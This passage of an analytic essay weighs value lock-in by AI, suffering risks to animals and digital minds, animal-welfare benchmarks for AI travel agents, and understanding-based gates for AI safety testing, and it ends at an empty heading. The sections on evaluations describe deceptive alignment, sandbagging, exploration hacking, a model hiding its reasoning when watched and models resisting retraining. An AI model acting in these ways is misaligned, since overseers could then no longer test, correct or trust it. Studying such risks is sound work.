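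According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, an article in the student paper The Harvard Salient, Ball's remedies include keeping some knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The article objects that this would create a monopoly. The objection is fair, since exclusive access to the best systems is also one of the three routes to an AI-enabled coup.

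On 25 November, the news site Axios reported on views inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Dario Amodei that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this. Amodei called the suggestion that he wants to surrender human free will "absurd" in a reply that thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* reprints at length. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better or faster decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a large task alone, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His view of the latter was mixed.

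Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The blogger thezvi looked for contradictions in Amodei's public record, and the closest thing to one was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. That is decent evidence about what Amodei says in public, but it doesn't settle what his employees believe, and neither do anonymous sources speaking about a competitor. CIOL reports in *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for praising human agency while selling ever more capable automation.

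People who reject handover face the harder question of what to do instead. thezvi also opposes it, but complains that "Handover is not the plan" is not a plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence at all, is either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses the researcher Boaz Barak's proposal that people stay in charge by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and keep dangerous systems weak. This would need a cap on the rate of progress, and by thezvi's account Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that opposing handover in principle is easy, but organisations keep giving more of themselves over to AI because the ones that do so succeed.

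Hardly anybody in this exchange discussed animals or digital minds. Ball calls his position "human chauvinism", and according to The Harvard Salient he thinks human interests should dominate the world even if AI systems join the conversation. A suffering-focused reader might find that alarming, since a permanent rule that human interests come first could leave every other mind without protection. But people can change their minds, which gives the same reader a reason to want them in charge. An AI with the right values would be better for animals than either the permanent rule or human control, though one with the wrong values might be worse.

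### What suffering-focused thinkers fear

Sotala and Gloor suggest that a civilisation could meet a fate worse than extinction, just as a person can meet a fate worse than death. In one study they describe, most of the severely ill hospital patients said that incontinence, depending on a feeding tube, or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than dying. Many were imagining these conditions rather than living with them, so their answers may be unreliable. Sotala and Gloor find firmer evidence in people who have chosen euthanasia where it is legal.

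They separate three outcomes that are easy to run together:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population at some time suffers terribly, and the population is so large that this fraction outweighs all past suffering on Earth.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, more people at some time have lives full mostly of suffering than have lives full mostly of happiness.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones across everybody who will ever live.

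A mostly happy world could still contain astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds were suffering, a visitor would probably never meet one of the sufferers, but there would be 10¹⁶ of them, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

#### Animals beyond Earth

Some of these minds could be animals. DiGiovanni lists futures in which a civilisation spreads wildlife through the universe without considering the animals' suffering, or runs detailed simulations of evolution. No one in either case would want the animals to suffer. Settlers who released familiar species on a new planet would see themselves as bringing it to life. But many wild animals produce hundreds or thousands of young, most of which starve or get eaten soon after birth, and the settlers would reproduce this on every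 planet they filled. A simulation of evolution detailed enough to be scientifically useful might contain creatures that feel what the real animals felt.

In his 2011 essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik names spreading wildlife and running sentient simulations as two of the main ways that settling space could go wrong. He concludes that space settlement would probably increase total suffering even if human values guided it. This puts him at odds with people who see settling space as the point of surviving.

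#### Digital minds as tools

DiGiovanni worries that civilisations might exploit digital minds for computing, which could happen through ordinary business decisions. For example, a company needs a system that avoids mistakes, and the version that learns fastest happens to have something like pain. The company makes a billion copies. Its accounts don't record their suffering, and the law treats them as software.

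A recent proposal shows how caution about AI could lead to this. thezvi reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has published a paper in favour of "neutralization", or removing from AI systems whatever might give grounds for saying they deserve rights. A suffering-focused person could welcome this if it removed the systems' capacity to suffer, but if it only stopped them from showing signs of suffering, it would hide the victims from anyone who might have helped. thezvi opposes the idea for other reasons as well, including that it would damage alignment and turn AI systems into adversaries.

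#### Cruel rulers

DiGiovanni also worries about malevolent or vengeful agents gaining control of powerful technology. Dictators have tortured people systematically, but their victims eventually died, and the number of guards and prisons was limited. A ruler with digital victims would face neither limit. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) focuses on people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann note in it that such people have risen to the top of governments before. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might also turn out vengeful, because training could favour vengefulness for some of the same reasons that evolution favoured it in humans.

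#### Threats between AI systems

An AI could deliberately cause suffering without enjoying it. Suppose two AI systems control different parts of space. One cares about the welfare of digital minds, and the other wants more territory. The second threatens to create and torment a trillion such minds unless the first gives up some of its territory. It may have no feelings about these minds and threaten them only because its rival cares about them.

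If the rival always gives in, it will get more threats, so it may commit to never giving in. The first system may already have committed to carrying out every threat, because its threats wouldn't be believed if it were known to bluff. Once both have committed, the torture happens, though both would have preferred to avoid it. This is why DiGiovanni rates research on AI designs less prone to destructive conflict among the most robust ways to reduce s-risks.

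The threat works only because the victim's side cares about suffering, so a compassionate civilisation would be an attractive target. Baumann has suggested a strange but sensible defence called a surrogate goal. Designers would make an AI dislike something harmless, such as platinum spheres of one exact size, as much as it dislikes suffering. A blackmailer could then threaten to make spheres instead of causing suffering, and carrying out the threat would do no harm. The defence would work only if the AI really did care about the spheres as its designers intended and the blackmailer believed that it did.

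### Why indifference can do more harm than malice

In *A Typology of S-Risks* (2018), Baumann calls suffering "incidental" when it is a by-product of the most efficient way to do something else. Those responsible may not care about it, or may dislike it but be unwilling to accept a less efficient alternative. Factory farming fits this description. Most people who buy eggs have nothing against hens and might prefer that they lived well, but eggs from caged hens are cheaper.

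Indifference has several advantages over malice as a cause of suffering. It is far more common, so it needs no unlikely person to come to power. It comes with a profit, which means that it grows with the economy and that competition rewards it. It also provokes less resistance. People organise against a torturer, but they have to learn to see a by-product as a wrong in the first place, and the victims can't explain it to them. An AI that inherited ordinary human attitudes to farm animals would have this fault without any malfunction. (Researchers have begun to measure the attitudes that current models hold.)

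None of this guarantees that indifference is worse overall. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an indifferent civilisation spreads through space and one in a hundred of its minds suffers severely, and a 1% chance that a sadistic one spreads and one in ten does. The expected share of minds suffering severely is then 0.5% from indifference and 0.1% from malice, so indifference is five times worse. But if only one in a thousand minds in the indifferent civilisation suffered severely, malice would be twice as bad. And if deliberate torture were ten times as intense as incidental suffering, malice would be worse in both cases. These probabilities are made up, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

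People who work on s-risks therefore disagree about where to concentrate. DiGiovanni favours preventing the worst plausible outcomes over making typical futures a little kinder, because some futures could be far worse than typical ones. That tends to favour work on conflict and malevolence. S-risk researchers also differ about probability. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, whereas DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks look much less likely than extinction. Both claims can be true, because DiGiovanni's covers only the worst s-risks, but they would lead to different funding priorities.

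### The rankings side by side

The table ranks eight lock-ins by how bad they would be, regardless of how likely they are. "Stated" means a named source makes the judgement, and "inferred" means it follows from the camp's general view but nobody cited here makes it in those terms. Neither camp has published a complete ranking, and members of each would dispute some entries.

| Lock-in | Extinction-focused view | Suffering-focused view |
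|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI destroys humanity and fills space with things that feel nothing | Among the worst: everything of value is gone (stated by Bensinger and colleagues for extinction) | Bad for those killed, but less bad than a future full of suffering (inferred) |
| A cruel dictatorship with digital or human victims | Among the worst, perhaps worse than extinction (stated by Sotala and Gloor for many value systems) | Among the worst: deliberate and extreme suffering (stated by DiGiovanni) |
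| AI systems fight and carry out threats | Very bad, especially if humans are among the victims (inferred) | Among the worst: suffering becomes a weapon (stated by DiGiovanni as a leading concern) |
| A small group seizes power but isn't cruel | Very bad: nobody can correct its mistakes (stated by Ord for an inescapable dystopia) | Middling, depending on how it treats other minds (inferred) |
| Humans gradually lose all influence | Very bad: an existential catastrophe (stated by Kulveit and colleagues) | Uncertain, depending on what the economy then runs on (inferred) |
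| People hand control to an aligned superintelligence | Disputed: unacceptable to OpenAI, welcome to Alexander (both stated) | Good or terrible, depending on whether it cares about all minds (inferred) |
| A comfortable future without much suffering misses most of its possible value | A great loss (stated by Moorhouse and MacAskill), but much better than extinction (inferred) | Close to the best realistic outcome (inferred) |
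| A thriving human civilisation is indifferent to animals and digital minds | Flawed, but usually better than extinction (inferred) | Very bad, and on strict views worse than an empty universe (inferred) |

The two camps agree most about the cruel dictatorship. Extinction-focused thinkers can oppose it because it ends humanity's chance of doing better, and suffering-focused thinkers because it causes extreme suffering. People with rights-based views also condemn it, because a mind that suffers terribly with no way out has lost any meaningful autonomy. Work to keep malevolent people away from the most powerful AI should therefore appeal to almost everyone.

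They disagree most about the thriving civilisation in the last row. Suppose it contains a trillion happy people and 100 billion digital minds in misery. Under the crude scoring that Sotala and Gloor suggest, +1 for a happy life, –1 for a miserable one and 0 for nobody existing, this civilisation scores +900 billion and an empty universe scores 0. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering symmetrically, would want to rescue the digital minds but would prefer this future to extinction.

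If each miserable life counts 20 times as much as a happy one, the score becomes 1 trillion minus 2 trillion, which is worse than an empty universe. The empty universe scores higher at any weight above 10. Some people reach the same conclusion without weights because they think creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral, a view DiGiovanni calls the Asymmetry. On this view, the happiness of a trillion future people can't make up for the suffering of the digital minds.

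Whether digital minds can suffer, and how many of them there are, could change these verdicts as much as moral theory does. A person who counts suffering 20 times as heavily but gives only a 10% chance that these minds feel anything would subtract 200 billion instead of 2 trillion, and would then prefer the civilisation. If two trillion of them were in misery, even the classical utilitarian's score would be negative. Sotala and Gloor say that classical utilitarians would want to avoid a permanent surplus of suffering under all circumstances. So people who rank this civilisation comfortably above extinction are assuming that few digital minds are in misery, or that such minds can't suffer.

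Someone can judge that an empty universe would be better than some particular future without trying to bring one about. Tomasik, who is as pessimistic as anyone about settling space, thinks that because many people care deeply about humanity's survival and spread, those who want to reduce suffering should let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering along the way. Sotala and Gloor similarly advise looking for measures that lower one risk without raising the other, so that the camps needn't fight over the trade-off. Whether slower AI development is such a measure depends partly on which of these lock-ins it would make less likely.

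## Do today's AI systems already carry values we might regret making permanent?

Indifference to animals is an easy flaw for an AI to pick up, because language models learn from text written by people, and most people share the flaw to some degree. A model learns which words tend to occur together, so if writers mostly mention pigs as food and seldom as creatures with minds, the model will too. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) pointed this out before ChatGPT existed. Researchers have since measured how much of this bias the models have absorbed.

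### What models say about animals

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a soft new pigskin jacket. The models were asked whether each remark was speciesist, meaning that it discriminates by species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, they called 86% of the remarks speciesist but only 34% wrong. They judged remarks about fur wrong most often (49%) and remarks about meat least often (28%), a ranking that roughly matches Western opinion.

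A model would have to condemn every leather jacket to score 100%. The 34% therefore measures how far the models are from the researchers' ethics, and a reader who sees nothing wrong with leather will think the models got it right. That disagreement makes it hard to guard against lock-in, because if ordinary attitudes to farm animals are a mistake, the models and their overseers share it, and the overseers would find nothing to fix.

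The models' responses in another of their tests are harder to defend on any ethical view. The researchers asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with it 59% of the time on average, though Gemini 1.5 Pro usually objected. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. Pigs don't obviously suffer less than dogs, so the models seem to have learned which animals Westerners eat.

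On some measures, the models were less speciesist than people. Americans average about 3.6 on a seven-point questionnaire in which higher scores mean more speciesism, and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. The questionnaire was probably in their training data, so they may have learned which answers sound enlightened. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults or children showed.

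The oddest result came when seven models had to choose which of two dying patients should get medicine that could treat only one. When the patients were a human and a chimpanzee with equal cognitive abilities, all seven showed no preference. When the chimpanzee was more able, five chose the chimpanzee. Nearly all the models also favoured the more able of two humans, and much more strongly than people do. Making that value permanent would be bad for people with severe cognitive disabilities, and if digital minds came to think better than humans, it would be bad for everyone else too. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the models may have relied on ability only because the question drew attention to it.

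Newer models didn't reliably condemn more of the remarks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of them, and Gemini's rate fell by about six percentage points with each version. This is weak evidence that better alignment with people won't automatically help animals.

Other benchmarks grade longer answers. For AnimalHarmBench (2025), Artūrs Kaņepājs and colleagues gave language models questions from Reddit and some synthetic ones, and had another model judge the answers for potential harm to animals. Of its two successors in 2026, ANIMA grades the quality of a model's moral reasoning about animals. MANTA uses everyday requests that affect animals without saying so, followed by three rounds of counterarguments, to test whether a model keeps any concern it expressed. According to *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues,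 2026), all of these tests grade only what a model writes, so a model that does well on them might still buy a ticket to a bullfight.

### What models do when they book the tickets

Brazilek and colleagues had ten models act as travel agents, with tools to search for activities and buy tickets. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. The agent finds seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a night tour of the Royal Alcázar. The customer doesn't mention animals, and the researchers wrote the listings so that the bullfight fits the request best. They also varied the prices, ratings and order of the options, and ran each version three times, for 156 bookings per model.

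Acting as a travel agent, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harming animals 64.7% of the time, about the same as the 65% expected from random choice. The other nine models did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest at 19%. Scoring below random doesn't show that a model prefers cruelty, because an agent that cared only about giving customers what they asked for would book a bullfight whenever they requested one and score about 0%. Compared with that agent, the models showed some apparent concern for animals, though the scoring also gave credit for refusing to book anything. Nobody has yet tested human travel agents on the same requests, and many of them would presumably book the bullfight too.

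The differences between scenarios are more informative than the averages. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They almost never turned down camel rides in Morocco. Brazilek and colleagues found that the models did better on activities where more of the news coverage, web searches and encyclopaedia text concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). With only 13 activities, this could easily be partly luck. If the correlation holds up, the models have learned which practices campaigners have made notorious, rather than a general concern for animals that they could apply to a new case. An AI frozen today would then protect the animals whose treatment campaigners had publicised by its training date and ignore the rest, much as the machine of 1800 would have done with people.

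A more hopeful finding came when Brazilek and colleagues also ran the test with the agent working for a fictional company, Lithos Journeys. The company's instructions say that it favours trips that are good for "the people, animals, and places" they touch, but don't rule out any activity. Scores rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points, with an average gain of 48, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The researchers accept that the models may simply have been following instructions. Either way, whoever writes the instructions has a great deal of influence over how the agent treats animals, and most companies have no reason to mention animals in theirs.

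### What developers write about animals and AI welfare

AI developers also write much longer instructions, which shape a model before any customer uses it. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution lists many things for Claude to weigh, including the interests of non-human beings that matter morally, which would cover animals. It is also unusually open about Claude's own moral status. *Microsoft AI CEO*, an article by Mustafa Suleyman in Mint, quotes its statement that Anthropic is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and its 2025 versions instructed models not to claim confidently that they were conscious or that they weren't.

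Anthropic has acted on its uncertainty. When retiring an old model, Opus 3, the company interviewed it about its preferences and gave it a blog because the model had asked to keep sharing its reflections. The Irish Times' *‘I apologised to Claude’* (2026) reports that in October the company announced a ban on users who are "abusive or cruel" to Claude.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is a serious mistake. He says AI systems feel nothing and must stay that way, because people may be unable to control a system that believes it has rights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), he wants people to focus on the welfare of humans, animals and the natural environment. He would change his mind if evidence of consciousness appeared, but he would then call for all AI development to stop until developers could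 design consciousness out.

His best argument is that Anthropic's approach is circular. The company trains Claude on a document suggesting that Claude might matter morally, Claude then writes about its inner life, and people take this writing as a sign that it might matter morally. This seems right, so Claude's reports about itself are poor evidence of consciousness. But denials from a model trained to deny being conscious would be equally poor evidence. Whichever attitude developers choose, the next models will repeat it to millions of people, and it could become the accepted view without anyone having found out whether it is true.

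A permanent mistake about digital minds could be terrible in either direction. Suffering-focused thinkers fear that a civilisation will be indifferent to such minds, but it could also give up resources, or even control of its future, to machines it wrongly believes can feel.

### Engineering away the grounds for rights

If neutralization, which the Center for AI Safety proposed in late 2026, removed every ground for AI rights, nobody would wrong an AI by using it or switching it off, and nobody could argue that its welfare entitled it to power. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, had already warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that legal rights might prevent people from shutting down a system that had begun to protect itself, according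 to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, a newsletter about digital minds.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has a parallel plan, qualiaphobic AI, which is to build AI systems that existing theories of consciousness count as non-conscious, or as close to that as possible. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that present systems are unlikely to be conscious anyway because of their architecture. Critics have compared the plan to a lobotomy. Hoel replies in *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that it is more like a prophylactic. If today's systems aren't conscious, they lose nothing. If they might become conscious, he thinks the alternative is worse, because companies would be creating conscious beings to work for them and then adjusting their brains until they were happy about it.

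The ethical case for this is reasonable, but the engineering looks doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* considers removing the parts of a model that resemble structures linked to consciousness in humans. Nobody knows whether this would make the model non-conscious, and Claude seems to need one of these structures to reason in several steps. Models also tend to rebuild important concepts after researchers remove them, often somewhere harder to find. If permanent removal were easy, developers could make an AI honest by removing its concept of deception.

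thezvi also expects neutralization to damage capabilities, and suggests that people who don't want AI systems worthy of rights should consider not building them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) raises a related worry about systems without moral autonomy. They would be less likely to arrive at good behaviour on their own, and if other AI systems had rights, being denied them might make these ones more hostile. Other research from CAIS, the Center for AI Safety itself, argues that safety can't rely on control alone, because caging a capable AI produces obedience under pressure and not real concern. That doesn't contradict the neutralization proposal, but it does suggest that a neutralized AI would still need some reason to treat people well.

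Animals could also lose out. Researchers at Google altered how a model internally represented having a mind, then gave it standard surveys. Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* reports that discouraging a model from attributing a mind to itself also made it less likely to attribute minds to animals. The model seems to have represented its own mind and animals' minds together, so suppressing one attribution weakened the other. The study measured survey answers and had not been peer reviewed, and the researchers think more targeted training data could reduce the effect. Still, a developer who trains a model not to claim a mind could unintentionally make it more dismissive of animals and never test for that change.

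### Models that learn from people who learn from models

If enough students publish answers they got from chatbots, an opinion could come to look like a consensus mainly because models kept repeating it. Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether fish feel pain and puts the answer in an essay that goes online. A later model trains on the essay, so it has slightly more text supporting the earlier model's answer, and it repeats that answer to the next student.

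*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), led by Tianyi Qiu, who also worked on *ProgressGym*, models this loop mathematically. People and an AI all try to estimate some true quantity, and they update their beliefs partly on what the others believe. The outcome depends on the number of agents, *N*, and on how much people and the AI trust each other, λ₁ and λ₂, with a critical point at (*N* – 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three settings of the product. At 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1.0, it still tended towards the truth, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in every simulation.

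A simple calculation gives a rough idea of why such a small change matters. Suppose one person's mistake influences the AI, which influences everyone else, who influence the AI again. If each round trip returns 90% of the influence from the one before, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 times the original. Good evidence can still outweigh that. If each round trip returns 110%, the total grows without limit, and an early mistake can outweigh everything people learn later.

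Under the formula, an AI with many users can cross the threshold even if it trusts each of them very little. With 100 million users and a λ₁ of 0.5, the product passes 1 as soon as λ₂ exceeds one in 50 million. But an AI that learns from more people may trust each of them less. If it divides a fixed amount of trust equally among its users, the number of users cancels out, and the result depends on the total amount of trust. Nobody has measured that total for a real chatbot and its users, so we can't use the formula to determine which side of the threshold we are on.

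Qiu and his colleagues also simulated the loop with language models and examined real conversations with GPT models. They reported that the diversity of ideas fell suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. But a new version may also attract different users or suit different tasks, which could explain the drop. Nor does a loss of diversity mean that people have settled on something false, since people also agree more when they learn the truth.

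This is weak evidence for permanent lock-in. The mathematical model concerns questions with a correct answer, and it isn't clear that "how much does a pig's pain matter?" has one in the same sense. The model also treats trust as fixed, but people who found out that a chatbot had misled them could stop trusting it. And we can infer little from changes over a few releases about what would last for centuries. The loop is better evidence for a more modest worry, that values could become narrower and harder to question while people are deciding what to lock in.

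### When a value outlasts the model

Some models have partly kept earlier values, including concern for animals, when developers trained them towards different ones. This persistence, like the measures against value drift, protects bad values as well as good ones. In the machine of 1800, it would have protected the acceptance of slavery along with any concern for cattle. Developers who want to be able to correct a model's mistakes therefore have to accept that somebody could also train away its virtues.

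Persistence may also increase as models improve. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025), a separate paper despite its name, predicts that models will become harder to steer as they become more competent and more aware of their situation. The change would be fairly sudden, and after it, reversing a preference would do more and more damage to the model's general abilities. Traits that had settled in this way would also be heritable. The paper specifies a test for each prediction, but these are still predictions. If they are right, the easiest time to correct a value is before the model that holds it becomes very capable.

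The best reason to doubt that any of this is lock-in is that models are soon replaced. Brazilek and colleagues published their results in July 2026 with GPT-5.5 as one of the newest models. By November, a single issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, listed GPT-6.2, a new Claude and two new Google models. A value that disappears when a company retires a model is far from one that lasts millions of years. The travel agents' habits could be gone by next summer, and probably would be if developers tested for them.

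A value can outlast a model only if something passes it on. Training text is probably the most lasting way this happens, since each new model learns from much of the same writing as the last, plus whatever people and models have added since, including writing about AI. Brazilek and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added invented documents about alignment to a model's training text, and the model reliably adopted the position they described. A constitution also carries over if a company keeps using it. It is much easier to change than the training text because a few people can rewrite it, though they are unlikely to rewrite a line that nobody has noticed is wrong.

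Models can also help to train their successors, by writing training examples or grading answers. A grader that doesn't treat booking a camel ride as wrong won't mark a new model down for it, and the new model may later become the grader. Claude wrote the 1,003 remarks that Jotautaitė and colleagues used to test other models, although three people checked them. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will read these examples and grades. Developers who replace a model every few months would then have many chances to correct its values, but they would have to know which ones to correct.

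## What would an understanding gate require, and has any slowdown used one?

In 2023 Evan Hubinger, who researches AI safety at Anthropic, proposed a safety standard based on how well developers understand their own models. Evaluators would examine the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it knew what kind of model its training had produced and why. The required level of understanding would rise as models became more capable.

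Hubinger expected the public to find this reasonable, since people generally want engineers to understand powerful machines before selling them. There are exceptions, such as general anaesthetics, which doctors used for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because patients reliably went to sleep and woke up again. Reliable results are good enough evidence for a drug, but an AI might know that it is being tested and behave differently.

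### Why testing behaviour may not be enough

Hubinger worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing only so that it will be released with its own goals intact. Such a model would be hard to detect because it would be capable and trying to avoid detection, so he thinks it may be easier to prevent one from developing.

In a follow-up, Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, distinguishes two things a tester might want to know. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, and an alignment evaluation measures when it would actually try. He then lists the ways of testing a model's behaviour and what each one takes for granted:

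- Testers can simply give the model tasks and look at its answers. This works only if the model isn't gaming the test, since nothing penalises a model that recognises a test and gives whatever answer suits it.
- They can first train the model on the task by rewarding success. Failing on purpose is then harder, because training should remove the habit. But a model could avoid ever trying the action that succeeds, which would leave nothing to reward. Hubinger's term for this is exploration hacking.
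- They can train the model on worked examples drawn from the same pool as the test questions. To fail now, the model would have to interfere with how training changes it. Hubinger thinks this is so difficult that testers can probably trust the method until models are well beyond human ability.

The most trustworthy of these methods is useful only for measuring capabilities. If testers train a model on questions about biological weapons, they learn whether it can master the subject, but not whether it would help someone build such a weapon. The training could also change the values they wanted to measure. Hubinger therefore adds a fourth kind of test, which measures the developer's understanding of the model, but he wrote "???" for the assumption behind it.

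Models can already recognise many tests. In a podcast episode for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) says safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that someone was testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading that reasoning. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Testers can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is checking, although recognising a test isn't the same as cheating on it.

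Deception matters most when a model's values secretly differ from those of its overseers. A model has no reason to hide a value they share. The machine of 1800, for example, would have told anyone who asked that it considered slavery acceptable. Likewise, researchers found the AI travel agents' indifference to camels by watching what the agents booked.

### What could count as understanding

Hubinger wanted a standard that didn't favour any one research method and was strict enough to catch dangerous failures. He said it was very unclear how a developer could prove it understood a model, and found none of the available tests sufficient.

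An understanding gate could require a developer to predict how its model will behave in new situations. Another researcher suggested a demanding version, in which a company would have to predict the exact probabilities its model gives to possible next words before it could train a larger one. The company could use AI to help, but only AI that had already passed the same test. Hubinger objected that a team can predict a model without understanding it, for example by training a similar model and seeing what that does. A deceptive model is also easy to predict as long as it keeps up the deception. The other researcher came to agree that passing such a test wouldn't be enough to show a model was safe, though he still thought it measured something important.

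A developer could instead explain which parts of the model cause a behaviour. In a method called causal scrubbing, testers take the parts that the explanation leaves out and replace their activity with activity from other inputs. If the behaviour survives, the explanation passes. But an explanation that includes the whole model would always pass, because it leaves nothing to replace. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, has tried to reduce this problem by searching for explanations automatically.

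Tests of prediction and explanation usually measure average performance over a sample, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something terrible in response to one input in a million, and testers check their explanation of the model on 10,000 random inputs. There is a 99% chance that the sample contains none of the dangerous inputs, so the explanation could get a perfect score while leaving out the mechanism that causes the terrible behavior. If the public later sent the model a billion requests, it would do the terrible thing about a thousand times. A deceptive model could be even harder to catch, because it could choose when to misbehave.

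One team can test other teams' understanding of a model by secretly training a flaw into it and asking them to find it. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes such an exercise at Anthropic, in which several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. But planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training, and people only plant what they recognise as flaws. If engineers in 1800 had run this test, they might have planted disloyalty to the Crown. Acceptance of slavery would already have been in the model, but they would not have counted it as a flaw.

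Hubinger's remaining suggestion was to make developers fix a bad behaviour by removing training data instead of adding more. A developer can often cover up a fault by adding examples of good behaviour, but to know what to remove, it needs some idea of where the fault came from. It would then have to retrain the model, and one training run for a leading model may cost nearly as much as any institution can afford. Hubinger agreed that this was too expensive to do literally and hoped someone would find a cheaper approximation. Indifference to farm animals would also be hard to fix this way, because the developer might have to remove most of what people have written about them.

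### Gates based on dangerous capabilities

Most gates that companies and politicians discuss depend on what a model can do. A developer may keep building until a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and must then show that it can control the model before going further. OpenAI, for example, has proposed requiring safeguards before each of a series of capability thresholds.

Hubinger gives a scheme that combines the two approaches. Developers first use capability tests to forecast whether the next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If it couldn't, they may train it. If it could, they have to be confident that it wouldn't try, which he thinks will eventually require real understanding of the model. The scheme therefore lets developers keep scaling without understanding their models until they forecast that the next one could cause a catastrophe.

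Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Such testing is sensible for preventing catastrophes, but it does little about flawed values in a model that obeys its makers. The machine of 1800 could have passed these tests. Its makers had put it in charge of the law, so it wouldn't have needed to hack anything, design a weapon, disobey them or improve itself.

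Capability gates are popular partly because some of their tests have clear answers. Rodriguez points out that a model either can or can't find unknown security flaws in software that billions of people use, and Astra was able to find them. But she notes that these gates tend to apply once a model is already close to dangerous, when hackers could steal it or it might try to escape.

Companies also set their own standards. Anthropic sorts its models into "AI safety levels", modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Rodriguez objects that each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A clause like that in an understanding gate could let a company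 drop the gate as soon as one competitor ignored it.

### Amodei's aim for 2027

In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. An understanding gate could have used that goal as its standard. His longer-term ambition was a kind of brain scan for models that would have a high probability of finding problems such as tendencies to lie, deceive or seek power. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models. Developers could scan a model, train it further to fix any problems they found, then scan it again to check whether the training had worked.

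He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable interpretability could come three to nine years after the systems it was needed for. He hoped that American export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. That would help only if interpretability became reliable earlier than those dates or the AI systems arrived later.

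A gate that required the full scan might therefore have held back larger models until the 2030s. But it would probably have shortened that delay, because companies that couldn't scale until they understood their models would have had a strong reason to move researchers into interpretability.

Amodei didn't ask for such a gate. He thought interpretability was too immature to mandate, since it wasn't clear what a law should require, and he preferred rules that made companies disclose how they used it. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists interpretability among the things he wanted developers to spend more time on in September 2026, alongside alignment, testing and better day-to-day operations. This suggests that interpretability could not yet find most problems. The deadline hasn't passed, especially if "by 2027" includes the year itself, but how much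 a scan could reveal about a model's values is still in dispute.

### A gate against digital suffering

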